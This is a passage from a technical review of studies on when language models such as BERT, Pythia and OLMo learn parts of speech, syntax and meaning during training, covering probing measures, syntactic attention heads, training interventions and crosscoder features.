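Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022), in *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, probed one run of the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT replications with different random starting weights. They reported that the model's knowledge of word forms was stable from step 20,000, while its knowledge of syntax fluctuated and its knowledge of the relations between sentences improved very slowly. But step 20,000 was the first checkpoint released after the start of training, so the model could have learned word forms at any time before then.

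Müller-Eberstein and colleagues took the 29 released checkpoints from each of five MultiBERT runs, which cover 2 million steps. They also retrained each run from its original starting weights to get 29 more per run from early in training, for a total of 290 checkpoints. The models learned both masked language modelling and next-sentence prediction, in which BERT judges whether one sentence follows another in the source text.

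For each of the nine properties in the study, a probe predicts a label for every token. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the probe finds. They averaged F1 over the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Property | Label for each token | Course of F1 during training |
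|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | word class | above 90% of final score by around step 10,000 |
| Topic | which of 20 newsgroups the message came from | above 90% of final score by around step 10,000 |
| Semantic tag | word-level category of meaning | similar, with more variation |
| Dependency | grammatical relation to another word | large early gain, settles near step 100,000 |
| Coreference | whether the token belongs to a coreferring expression | large early gain, settles near step 100,000 |
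| Named entity | person, organisation, date and so on | still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment | positive or negative review | early gain, then a small one after step 100,000 |
| Inference | whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | early gain, then a small one after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | whether the token is part of the answer | mostly near chance, slight gain after step 100,000 |

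Predicting some of these labels requires less than their names suggest. The coreference probe only has to recognise that "she" is part of some coreferring expression, not which person it refers to. The dependency probe has to recognise that a word is a subject, but doesn't have to find its verb.

### Codelength, angles and layers

F1 alone could not show how much the models had learned, because probes scored above 60 per cent on part of speech and coreference even before the models were trained. An untrained model still gives each word its own random vector, so a probe can memorise that the vector for "the" belongs to a determiner.

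Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also computed the codelength that Voita and Titov had introduced, in the following form:

L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y | x)] + KL(β ‖ γ)

The first term is again the number of bits needed to encode the labels, and the second is the number needed to encode the probe. Here x is a word's vector, y is its correct label and p is the probability the probe assigns to that label, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a label with probability 1/8 takes three. Training produces a distribution β over possible probe weights instead of a single set of weights, and E is the average over β. The second term measures how far β has moved from γ, a distribution chosen in advance that favours weights near zero, so it rises when the probe needs many large or precise weights.

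Each checkpoint's codelength was divided by that of the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model needs 800 bits for the labels and 400 for the probe, a codelength of 1,200 bits. If a later checkpoint needs 300 bits for each, the ratio is 50 per cent. If the probe then needs only 180 bits while the labels still need 300, the ratio drops to 40 per cent. The property has become easier to read out, even though F1 might not have changed.

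The second measure tracks where in the vector space a property is. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and a probe reads only certain directions among them. To compare two probes A and B, one describes each set of directions by perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of the matrices Q_A and Q_B, and computes

angles = arccos(singular values of Q_Aᵀ Q_B)

An angle of 0° means that the probes share a direction, and 90° means that their directions are perpendicular. For example, the two-dimensional directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6, which gives an angle of 53°.

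The third measure is the centre of gravity over layers, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues took from Tenney and colleagues. The probe receives a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights α during its own training. The centre of gravity is

centre of gravity = Σ i × α_i

where i is the number of the layer. A probe that puts weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on layers 2, 4 and 6 has a centre of gravity of 4.6. The number can mislead when the weights are spread out, because a probe that relies equally on layers 1 and 11 has its centre at layer 6.

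### What BERT learned and when

The probe scores began to improve after about 1,000 steps, and most of the gains came by step 10,000. The loss started to fall earlier, after about 100 steps. BERT could have been learning word frequencies at that point, as next-token models do in their earliest phase, but Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did not test this.

Codelength showed learning that did not appear in F1 scores. The codes for part of speech kept getting shorter after F1 levelled off at around step 10,000. The codes for coreference, question answering and inference also got shorter, although F1 on those tasks barely changed.

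The directions that represented each property also kept changing. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the angle between directions at consecutive checkpoints was around 45°, and by the end of training it was between 5° and 20°. Later checkpoints are much further apart, so the angle per step fell even more. At the same step, directions in models with different starting weights were more than 80° apart, even though the models' F1 scores were similar. Each run apparently represents the same property along different directions.

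Related tasks shared directions, with part of speech close to dependency and inference overlapping with question answering. These similarities were strongest from about step 10,000 to step 100,000 and weakened later. Some of the pattern was already there at step 0, before BERT had learned anything, so some of it must come from the words and labels in the test data.

A breakdown by label shows that BERT learned different parts of syntax and meaning at different times. Results for most parts of speech changed little after step 10,000, but nouns continued to improve. Among named entities, times and numbers levelled off early, while people and organisations kept improving, probably because BERT was still encountering new names. Among dependencies, function words levelled off first, relations between clauses took until about step 100,000, and modifiers improved further after that. Müller-Eberstein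 and colleagues suggest that BERT gets better at combining information over long distances in this late phase, which would also help with sentiment and inference.

Their summary that BERT acquires syntax rapidly after 0.5 per cent of training, or 10,000 steps, therefore describes parts of speech better than sentence structure. The score for topic had nearly reached its final value while the score for relations between clauses was still improving.

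Fine-tuning gave broadly similar results. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints on each task. Most tasks reached 90 to 95 per cent of their final performance from the checkpoint at step 20,000, but not from step 5,000. Part-of-speech tagging needed no pre-training, since a model with random weights could learn it from the labelled data. The dependency task benefited from pre-training until the end.

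The five runs make it unlikely that the order is an accident of one set of starting weights. But the study is correlational, as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues note, so it cannot show that BERT needs one kind of knowledge to learn another. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, such as suppressing syntactic attention while BERT trains. It is also unclear how far the timings apply to next-token prediction. The team tried several larger next-token models, but the scores had already levelled off by the earliest available checkpoints. Later studies of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints have followed internal features that change from single words to grammatical categories.

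### Do BERT's layers form a pipeline?

Before neural networks became standard, language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, another used these labels to analyse the sentence, and later programs identified names, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues argued that the order they found in BERT's layers matches this sequence.

Tenney and colleagues supported the claim with two measures, the centre of gravity and what they call the expected layer. They calculated the expected layer by giving a probe one more layer at a time and recording where its score improved. Both measures average over many sentences. In individual sentences, they found that BERT can depart from the order and use higher-level information to revise a lower-level decision. For instance, it might first represent an ambiguous word as a verb and later as part of a name.

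In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined these probes and similar ones by Jawahar and colleagues, and concluded that the separation into surface, syntactic and semantic layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their own probe, GridLoc, also accounts for a token's position in the sentence, training rounds and random seeds. With it, they found regularities stronger than those linked to depth. They doubt that layers alone are the best way to describe BERT's structure, though they do not deny that it has a linguistic basis.

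Measurements taken during training raise a separate problem for the pipeline. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that between steps 100 and 1,000, the centre of gravity for every task dropped into the lower half of BERT. The centres then rose until around step 10,000, but the tasks separated across the layers only gradually, until about step 500,000. Syntax ended up near the middle, with sentiment and inference higher. By the time the tasks had separated, scores for most of the properties had long been close to their final values, so BERT must have learned those properties without the finished pipeline. This finding also relies on the centre of gravity, so it has the same weaknesses as that measure.

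Information about topic moved towards the lower layers during training, which does not fit a pipeline in which meaning comes last. The shift makes sense if a single word, such as "goalkeeper" or "modem", is usually enough to identify the topic.

Lower layers do not always develop first. Chiang and colleagues found that ALBERT's layers near the output started with worse probe scores than those near the input, but improved faster and overtook them before declining again. Saphra and Lopez found that the second layer of the LSTM settled slightly before the first. Earlier work with a five-layer LSTM had found the opposite.

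### Why topic comes early in one study and late in another

Topic was among the first properties to settle in BERT and the last in the LSTM. A likely explanation is that BERT sees the words on both sides of a position, whereas an LSTM has to carry earlier words forward in a running state, and this one was trained on stretches of only 35 tokens. Next-sentence prediction may also have led BERT to learn topic early. In half of its training pairs, the second sentence was chosen at random, and a change of topic would often indicate this.

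The labels also differ. Telling 20 newsgroups apart is probably easier than telling 100 Wikipedia articles apart, since several articles may use similar vocabulary. Even the tagger that Saphra and Lopez trained specifically for topic identified the right article only 36 per cent of the time.

The two studies also probed different parts of the network. The BERT probe could draw on every layer, including the word vectors at the bottom, which probably hold much of the information about topic. Saphra and Lopez compared each layer separately, and their result for topic comes from the recurrent layers. That result may reflect how long the LSTM retains content words more than when it first learns which words belong to which topic.

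The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Saphra and Lopez began measuring later in training. BERT had processed about 133 million tokens by step 10,000, when its F1 score for topic was close to its final value. Saphra and Lopez first measured their LSTM after 227 million tokens. If the LSTM also had a rapid early phase, they would have missed it and seen only the slow changes that followed.

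The largest problem may be the similarity score, which averages over all directions, while topic may occupy only a few. Suppose two layers have 200 pairs of directions, of which 10 carry topic and match perfectly, and the other 190 correlate at 0.2. The average is only 0.24, even though a linear probe could easily read the topic. Averaging over all directions could also explain why the LSTM resembled the tagger with shuffled labels more than the real topic tagger. A network trained to recognise articles may discard the local detail that a language model needs, whereas one trained on meaningless labels is less likely to specialise in this way.

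Saphra and Lopez's own probes showed no late rise for topic. Those probes were weak evidence for the reasons given earlier, but together with the BERT results they make it doubtful that topic is learned late. The next-token models that Michaelov and colleagues studied also showed an effect of topical similarity within the first 100 steps. The LSTM result is better evidence that a recurrent network keeps improving its memory for context than that it learns topic after syntax.

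## The sudden appearance of syntactic attention in BERT

The probing studies of BERT mostly found gradual learning curves. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked attention heads that abruptly begin to link grammatically related words during training. They tested the role of this structure by changing how BERT trains.

### Scoring attention against grammar

An attention head is a part of a Transformer layer that passes information between words. For each word i, the head computes a weight α_ij for every word j in the text, which sets how much information it takes from word j. The weights for each word i sum to 1. The standard version of BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

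Chen and colleagues scored the heads by comparing them with dependency trees, in which every word but one has a parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" modifies "nests", so its parent is "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds", so its parent is "builds". Earlier studies of trained models had found heads that specialise in one such relation, such as the one between an object and its verb. Chen and colleagues call this tendency syntactic attention structure.

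They treat the strongest link in either direction as the head's guess at a word's parent:

guess for word i = the word j with the largest value of max(α_ij, α_ji)

If the strongest link between "ugly" and "nests" is 0.6 and the strongest between "ugly" and "builds" is 0.3, the guess is "nests", which is correct. For each grammatical relation, they then pick the head whose guesses are most often correct. The unlabeled attachment score is the share of words whose parent these heads identify, measured on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents.

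The method trains no classifier, so its scores cannot come from a probe that learned the task on its own. But it favors the model because it picks the best of 144 heads for each relation, and choosing which head to consult requires already knowing the word's relation. A high score therefore does not mean that the heads together produce a full analysis of the sentence.

### First the attention, then the minimal pairs

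Chen and colleagues trained BERT from three sets of starting weights on Wikipedia and books, using masked language modelling, and analysed the first 300,000 steps. They dated each sudden change to the step t where the curve f bends most sharply upwards:

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed interval, such as 5,000 steps. If a score is 10 at step 15,000, 12 at step 20,000 and 40 at step 25,000, the bend at step 20,000 is 28 − 2 = 26. This criterion marks the start of the fastest growth, so a score can already have risen slowly before that point.

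In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score rose sharply as the drop began, then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs began to rise sharply while the loss was still falling. Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the accuracies with continuous measures, so they are not a by-product of marking each answer right or wrong. On some BLiMP tests, however, accuracy fell when the attention structure appeared.

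Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the checkpoints on GLUE, a collection of tasks that mostly concern meaning, such as sentiment and inference. Scores on most of these tasks jumped when the attention structure appeared, before the break in BLiMP, so not all of syntax came before meaning. Some syntactic knowledge also appears before the attention structure. In the MultiBERT runs that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed, the part-of-speech score was close to its final value by step 10,000. The attachment score in those runs had levelled off by step 20,000, but the public checkpoints are too far apart to show when it rose.

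### Penalising and rewarding the structure

To test whether grammatical ability depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

new loss = masked-word loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers all pairs of a word and its parent, as identified by an automatic parser. The score γ is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head, plus the largest from j to i. If these weights are 0.7 and 0.2, γ is 0.9. A positive λ penalizes these links, so training suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards them and so promotes it. In a further setting, λ was 0.001 for the first 3,000 steps, to suppress the structure, and 0 after that.

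The table gives averages over three runs, first at step 100,000 and then at step 300,000. Lower loss is better, and BLiMP and GLUE scores are percentages.

| Setting | Masked-word loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77, then 1.55 | 74, then 75 | 74, then 74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 74, then 77 | 59, then 63 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 67, then 62 | 69, then 73 |
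| Suppressed to step 3,000 | 1.75, then 1.55 | 75, then 76 | 74, then 75 |

Suppression throughout training raised the loss and lowered grammatical accuracy, and neither sudden rise clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but they concede that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost, and the suppressed models still scored above chance. By step 300,000 their BLiMP score was close to that of the original 5-gram model, which suggests that much of their remaining ability could come from local word patterns. The size of the effect is uncertain because the standard errors on BLiMP at that step are 5 points for both the suppressed and the ordinary models.

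At step 300,000, the suppressed models were 13 points behind on BLiMP, which tests grammar, but only 1 point behind on GLUE, which tests tasks about meaning. The models with promoted structure did well on BLiMP and worst on GLUE. Fine-tuning could have rebuilt some of the suppressed links, but the scores don't support the idea that BERT must develop syntactic attention before it can learn to handle meaning.

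The suppressed models' loss had its own early break, at about step 6,000, and for a while they predicted masked words better than the ordinary models. When Chen and colleagues tested them on passages of different lengths, their predictions improved first on long passages and later on short ones. They also paid less attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues infer that these models instead relied on distant content words, somewhat like a model that ignores word order. The evidence is indirect, because attention weights are an unreliable guide to which words matter for a prediction.

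Brief suppression made the attention structure appear earlier and more strongly once the penalty ended. At step 100,000 the loss was only 0.02 lower than in ordinary training, and by step 300,000 the difference had vanished. Chen and colleagues had selected the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest loss at step 100,000, which may exaggerate its advantage. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump in attention, and sufficiently long suppression prevented it. Ending the penalty at around step 6,000, in the middle of the early break, produced the worst models.

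### What the intervention adds to probing

Checkpoints can show that syntactic attention appears before BLiMP accuracy rises, but some other change in the network could have caused both. Across the 25 finished MultiBERT models, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attachment score and either the loss or BLiMP accuracy, which on its own would suggest that the attention structure is unimportant. The penalty provides stronger evidence because it acts on the attention links while BERT is learning. When they made syntactic attention rise at different points in training, BLiMP accuracy still rose after it.

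However, the penalty may have removed more than syntax. Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so a model that cannot link them also has trouble using short word sequences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely associated factor could be responsible. Penalising links between equally close but unrelated words would help separate these explanations, but none of their settings does this. The attachment score is also only one measure of syntactic knowledge, and a model can store such knowledge in its word vectors even if none of its attention heads matches a grammatical relation.

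Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether a fully trained next-token model uses such heads. GPT-2 small has four heads that usually link a verb to its subject. In openings such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four to attend only to "bed" and compared the probabilities of "blooming" and "made" as the next word. They scaled the result so that 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means it treats "bed" as the subject.

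The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly favoured the true subject. On this measure, the effect was not significantly larger than when the same intervention was applied to four random heads. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a larger effect for the subject heads. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network may carry the same information, or that the heads were more important earlier in training. The latter explanation would reconcile their result with the BERT experiment, but they could not test it because GPT-2 has no public checkpoints from training.

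### Why the change might be sudden

Training for longer usually also means training on more text. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the two by training small BERT models on fixed collections of text of different sizes and examining each model at its lowest validation loss. The attachment score rose sharply over a narrow range of collection sizes. This suggests that the heads need a certain amount of data to specialise, however long the model trains.

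They then analysed a one-layer attention model mathematically. Its task is to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise, where the informative token can carry several hidden signals. What matters is the ratio

α = number of training sequences / length of each token's vector

In one version of the task, a signal is constant in one direction and flips its sign at random in another. Below a critical α, two heads both learn to detect only the constant part. Above it, each head detects a different sign of the flipping part. When several signals differ in strength, the heads learn them from strongest to weakest as α grows. In a limiting case, the curvature of the loss near the starting point determines both the critical amount of data and when the heads specialise during training.

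The theory could explain a sudden jump without any change in the training procedure, but its signals are random directions, not grammatical relations. Catteau and colleagues add that experiments on networks of finite size cannot establish a phase transition in the strict mathematical sense.

### Next-token models and the syntactic sensitivity index

A similar jump occurs in next-token training. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) computed the attachment score for Pythia and for small GPT-2 models trained for the study. The score rose suddenly in both, and gains on BLiMP followed. In Pythia the rise came at about 2 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000, which is also when its predictions most resemble those of bigram and trigram models. Heads that copy repeated sequences from earlier in the text emerged in the same early phase, so the timing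 alone cannot show that the syntactic heads caused the gains. Aoyama and Wilcox also suppressed specialised heads during training, but they did so to study how well the models predict human reading times.

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, measured syntactic specialisation without using attention. They fed both sentences of each BLiMP pair to a model, averaged the word vectors at each layer, and subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's vector from the grammatical one's. The syntactic sensitivity index for a phenomenon such as agreement is then

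index = average similarity within the phenomenon − average similarity to other phenomena

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two difference vectors. If the agreement pairs have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another and 0.05 to all other pairs, the index is 0.25. A high value means the model responds to agreement errors consistently, and differently from how it responds to other errors. Pairs within a phenomenon often swap similar words, such as "laughs" and "laugh", so part of the index may reflect word forms.

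Duan and colleagues calculated an index for each neuron that compares how consistently it responds within a linguistic phenomenon with its responses elsewhere. They trained several GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, saving checkpoints at each doubling from 1 million to 2,048 million tokens, and also examined Pythia models. The index stayed near zero up to 2 million tokens and then increased gradually. Signs of specialisation appeared first for ellipsis, as in "and he can too", in the lower layers. Specialisation for agreement between determiner and noun developed more slowly and peaked in the upper layers. The index changed along with BLiMP accuracy.

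Switching off the selected neurons made GPT-2 much worse at predicting grammatical sentences, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. This shows that the selected neurons matter for prediction, but switching them off may have damaged much more than the model's grammar. A drop in BLiMP accuracy would have been more specific evidence. Two GPT-2 models with different starting weights shared only 1.49 per cent of their selected neurons, and Duan and colleagues conclude that the models use distinct circuits. But neuron numbers don't correspond across separately trained networks, so the overlap would be low even if the circuits worked in the same way.

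They also describe a "critical period" that ends at about 16 million tokens, after which models with different starting weights supposedly converge. But their statistical comparison shows more divergence late in training, so the end point is doubtful. Even as a rough estimate, 16 million tokens is far from the timing in the attention studies.

| Models | Objective | Measure | When it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
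| BERT, Chen and colleagues | masked | attachment score | about 2.6 billion tokens |
| Pythia, Aoyama and Wilcox | next-token | attachment score | about 2 billion tokens |
| Small GPT-2, Aoyama and Wilcox | next-token | attachment score | about 64 million tokens |
| GPT-2, Duan and colleagues | next-token | sensitivity index | gradually, from about 2 million tokens |

The BERT figure comes from 20,000 steps, each with 256 sequences of 512 tokens. BERT predicts only 15 per cent of those tokens, or about 390 million. Token counts are also a poor scale for comparing models, because Aoyama and Wilcox found that the timing also depends on how often training updates the weights, and smaller batches give more updates for the same text. The sensitivity index may also respond to early differences between word forms, well before any head reliably links a verb to its subject.

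## Pythia and OLMo: features that change from single words to grammatical categories

Most of the measures of syntax described so far start from a linguistic category, such as "noun" or "object of a verb". Probing studies of training assume that changes in a probe's score directly reflect what the model is acquiring, but *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* points out that nobody has independently validated this assumption. An alternative is to break the model's internal vectors into features without using labels, then examine what each feature responds to. Two groups have followed such features through the training of next-token models, including Pythia and OLMo.

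### One dictionary for several checkpoints

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a word's vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The list is the dictionary, and each entry is a feature. Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength on this word, and b is a fixed offset. Strengths are never negative, and nearly all are zero for any one word. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages where its strength is highest.

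Separate autoencoders for separate checkpoints would produce unrelated dictionaries, so there would be no direct way to follow a feature over time. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, instead used crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from several checkpoints at once. They ran the same text through each checkpoint c and recorded the vector x_c of every token at the middle layer. The crosscoder combines these vectors into a single set of strengths f, and then reconstructs each checkpoint's vector with a separate matrix of directions D_c:

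f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

The sum runs over the checkpoints, E_c is a learned matrix for each of them, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

loss = Σ ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ Σ fᵢ × length of dᵢ at checkpoint c

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3, and its direction has lengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 at three checkpoints. It adds 3 × (0 + 0.5 + 1) = 4.5 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. A nonzero length at the first checkpoint would increase the penalty, so training keeps that length near zero unless the feature helps to reconstruct that checkpoint's activations. The lengths therefore indicate when the feature is absent, weak or strong.

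### How much a feature matters for agreement

A feature can be present without affecting the model's predictions. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if they set a feature to zero while the model chose between two verb forms. One of their test items begins "The octopi", where the correct continuation is "have" and the wrong one is "has". They define

m = log p(wrong form) − log p(correct form)

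indirect effect = m without the feature − m with the feature

Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, so m is −1.10. If removing the feature changes these to 0.4 and 0.3, m rises to −0.29 and the indirect effect is 0.81. A positive value means the feature helped the model choose the correct form.

The relative indirect effect compares checkpoints by dividing the size of a feature's effect at one checkpoint, ignoring its sign, by the sum of the sizes at all of them. If the feature above has effects of 0.20, 0.61 and 0.81 at three successive checkpoints, the sum is 1.62 and the relative effects are 0.12, 0.38 and 0.50, so the feature matters mainly at the last two. These shares don't show how large the effects are, and a feature that harms agreement at one checkpoint and helps at the next looks the same as one that helps at both.

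Removing thousands of features one by one would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. To check these estimates, they removed the ten most important features for each task. The relative indirect effect predicted which checkpoint this would harm more, with an average rank correlation of about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. The lengths of the directions predicted this less well, with correlations of 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo.

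### From word endings to classes of nouns

Bayazit and colleagues studied three next-token models with about a billion parameters each. They picked checkpoints where accuracy or the internal vectors changed markedly, and always included the final one.

| Model | Checkpoints compared (billions of training tokens) | Agreement tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1, 4 and 286 | four sets from BLiMP |
| OLMo | 4, 33 and 3,048 | four sets from BLiMP |
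| BLOOM (multilingual) | 6, 55 and 341 | multilingual minimal pairs |

Pythia's accuracy on the agreement tests rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90 per cent at 4 billion. It learned agreement with irregular plurals earlier than agreement across a distracting clause. Aoyama and Wilcox found a sudden rise in Pythia's syntactic attention at about 2 billion tokens, between the first two checkpoints in the table.

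The next table shows the relative indirect effects of six Pythia features at each checkpoint.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
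| nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features respond to particular words or endings, and the later ones to groups of words. Prepositions could matter for agreement because in "The granddaughters of every customer", "of" signals that the next noun is not the subject. Features also kept changing after accuracy had levelled off at 4 billion tokens, so the model reached similar scores in partly different ways.

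Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models move from detecting specific tokens to representing higher-level syntactic patterns. Their full lists of features show this tendency, with several exceptions. In a crosscoder trained on the 1 billion and 4 billion checkpoints, a feature for regular plural nouns that refer to groups of people belonged entirely to the earlier checkpoint. When they compared 4 billion with 286 billion, a feature for both regular and irregular plurals belonged mostly to the earlier checkpoint, while one for plural nouns in computer code belonged to the later.

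OLMo also has exceptions. Its feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at 4 billion tokens, whereas the similar feature in Pythia mattered mostly at the end of training. Of the seven important features specific to OLMo's final checkpoint, three respond to line breaks and two have no interpretation.

Many of the later categories also combine grammar with meaning. "Plural nouns for people", for example, depends on both grammatical number and what the nouns refer to. The change from word forms towards broader classes therefore does not divide neatly into a syntactic stage and a semantic one. It is also the reverse of the order claimed for GPT-2, in which the model learns classes of verbs before individual verbs.

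### Features shared between languages

Because BLOOM was trained on many languages, Bayazit and colleagues could ask whether it first learns a category such as "relative pronoun" separately in each. At 550 million tokens, the important features included one for the French conjunction "et" and another for the English relative pronoun "that". By 6 billion tokens, a single feature responded to relative pronouns in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Its importance stayed about the same at 55 and 341 billion tokens.

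To measure sharing more broadly, they took the ten most important features for number agreement in each language and counted how many the languages shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, fell slightly for the European languages at 55 billion, and was considerably higher at 341 billion. Accuracy on the test was similar at the last two checkpoints, even though sharing had increased.

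Bayazit and colleagues describe this as language-specific features merging into universal ones. "Universal" overstates the result, because Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. Most of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the European languages share more because they use the same script and have similar agreement systems, whereas Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject. The amount of text may also matter, because Hindi made up only 2 per cent of the crosscoder's training text and English 35 per cent.

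The evidence for merging is also indirect. A crosscoder can show a language-specific feature losing importance while a shared one gains it, but this doesn't establish that the first turned into the second. Some features were also shared across languages early in training. One for plural nouns in six languages, including Hindi and Arabic, was important mainly at 6 billion tokens. Of the six features specific to the final checkpoint in the English and French tests, five had no interpretation and the sixth responded to punctuation.

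### Thirty-two snapshots of Pythia

Three checkpoints show only roughly when a feature appears. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 checkpoints of Pythia, from step 0 to step 143,000. It trains crosscoders on the middle layers of the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models and uses the length of a feature's direction to judge its strength at each checkpoint.

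Some features existed before training began. They respond to specific tokens, which even an untrained network represents differently from one another. These features weakened suddenly at around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Most other features began to form at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Feature directions from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those from after it. The preceding public checkpoint is at step 512, so the change could have started at any point between steps 512 and 1,000.

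Ge and colleagues then looked for types of feature that simple rules can identify. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that depend on the wider context. Aoyama and Wilcox, however, found attention heads that copy repeated sequences much earlier in Pythia's training. The two results are compatible if the heads form first and the model keeps developing features that use them, but neither study tests this.

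They also measured whether complex features come later. This is the closest either crosscoder study comes to a numerical test of the move from simple to abstract. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), based on the passages that activated them most. The ratings correlated with the step at which each feature was strongest (r = 0.31). The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. The test also used only the step at which each feature peaked, so a complex feature could begin to form early and take longer to reach full strength.

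Categories of word meaning become visible at about the same time as the turning point at step 1,000. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to Pythia's output layer, which computes the predicted probabilities and has one row of weights per token. Between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, or roughly steps 570 to 1,570, the rows reorganised and word categories defined by WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, could be decoded from them.

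He and colleagues also found that internal vectors can contain information before the output layer expresses it. When they trained small models with a higher learning rate for the output layer alone, this gap closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss. A late rise in scores on a behavioural test such as BLiMP may therefore be partly due to the output layer learning slowly.

### What a dictionary can split or miss

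A feature's label is a person's summary of the passages that activate it. Bayazit and colleagues wrote most of their labels themselves, without seeing the relative indirect effects, which reduces the risk that their expectations led them to describe later features more abstractly. Even so, their paper describes one Pythia feature in one place as responding to the singular noun "man", and in another as responding to "man" as part of a word, including in "manned aircraft". It describes another as responding either to the ending "-ists", which would make it a surface feature, or to plural nouns with that ending, which would make it partly grammatical.

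A dictionary can also split one category into several features. Among the important features in the Pythia comparison, at least three respond to regular plural nouns or to plural nouns for people, and another responds to plural nouns in technical writing. These could be separate categories, or parts of a single plural category that the crosscoder split. If it split the category differently at different checkpoints, a new feature might appear without the model learning anything new. Training crosscoders with different dictionary sizes and checking whether the same order appears would help rule this out.

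The crosscoder also loses some information. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's vectors with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. They attribute the smaller increases at early checkpoints to those models' already high loss. Whatever the reason, the crosscoder leaves out more of what the final model uses, so its list of late features is probably less complete than its list of early ones.

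Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, give another reason to expect omissions. They studied four next-token models (three Pythias and an OLMo) and three masked models, at eight checkpoints each. At each checkpoint, they broke the vectors into components and learned a mask that weights each component between 0 and 1. They then put the masked vectors back into the model and compared its new predictions with its original predictions.

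Masks trained to preserve the predictions kept a median of 6.6 per cent of the available weight, compared with 73.0 per cent for masks trained to reconstruct the vectors. The smaller masks reduced accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, even though the vectors they produced were poor copies of the originals. Much of the variation in a vector therefore seems to have little effect on the predictions. Crosscoders are trained to reproduce that variation, so they can use features to represent it and miss smaller components that the model relies on.

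Bernas and colleagues find new components at every checkpoint and do not follow individual ones, so despite the paper's title, they do not date the appearance of particular concepts. They also warn against reading their curves as onset times. The curves show that masking generally disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia and OLMo models, but less in EuroBERT-210M, one of the masked language models. Because the models also differ in training text and design, this contrast cannot be attributed to the training objective.

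### Do next-token models also learn syntax early?

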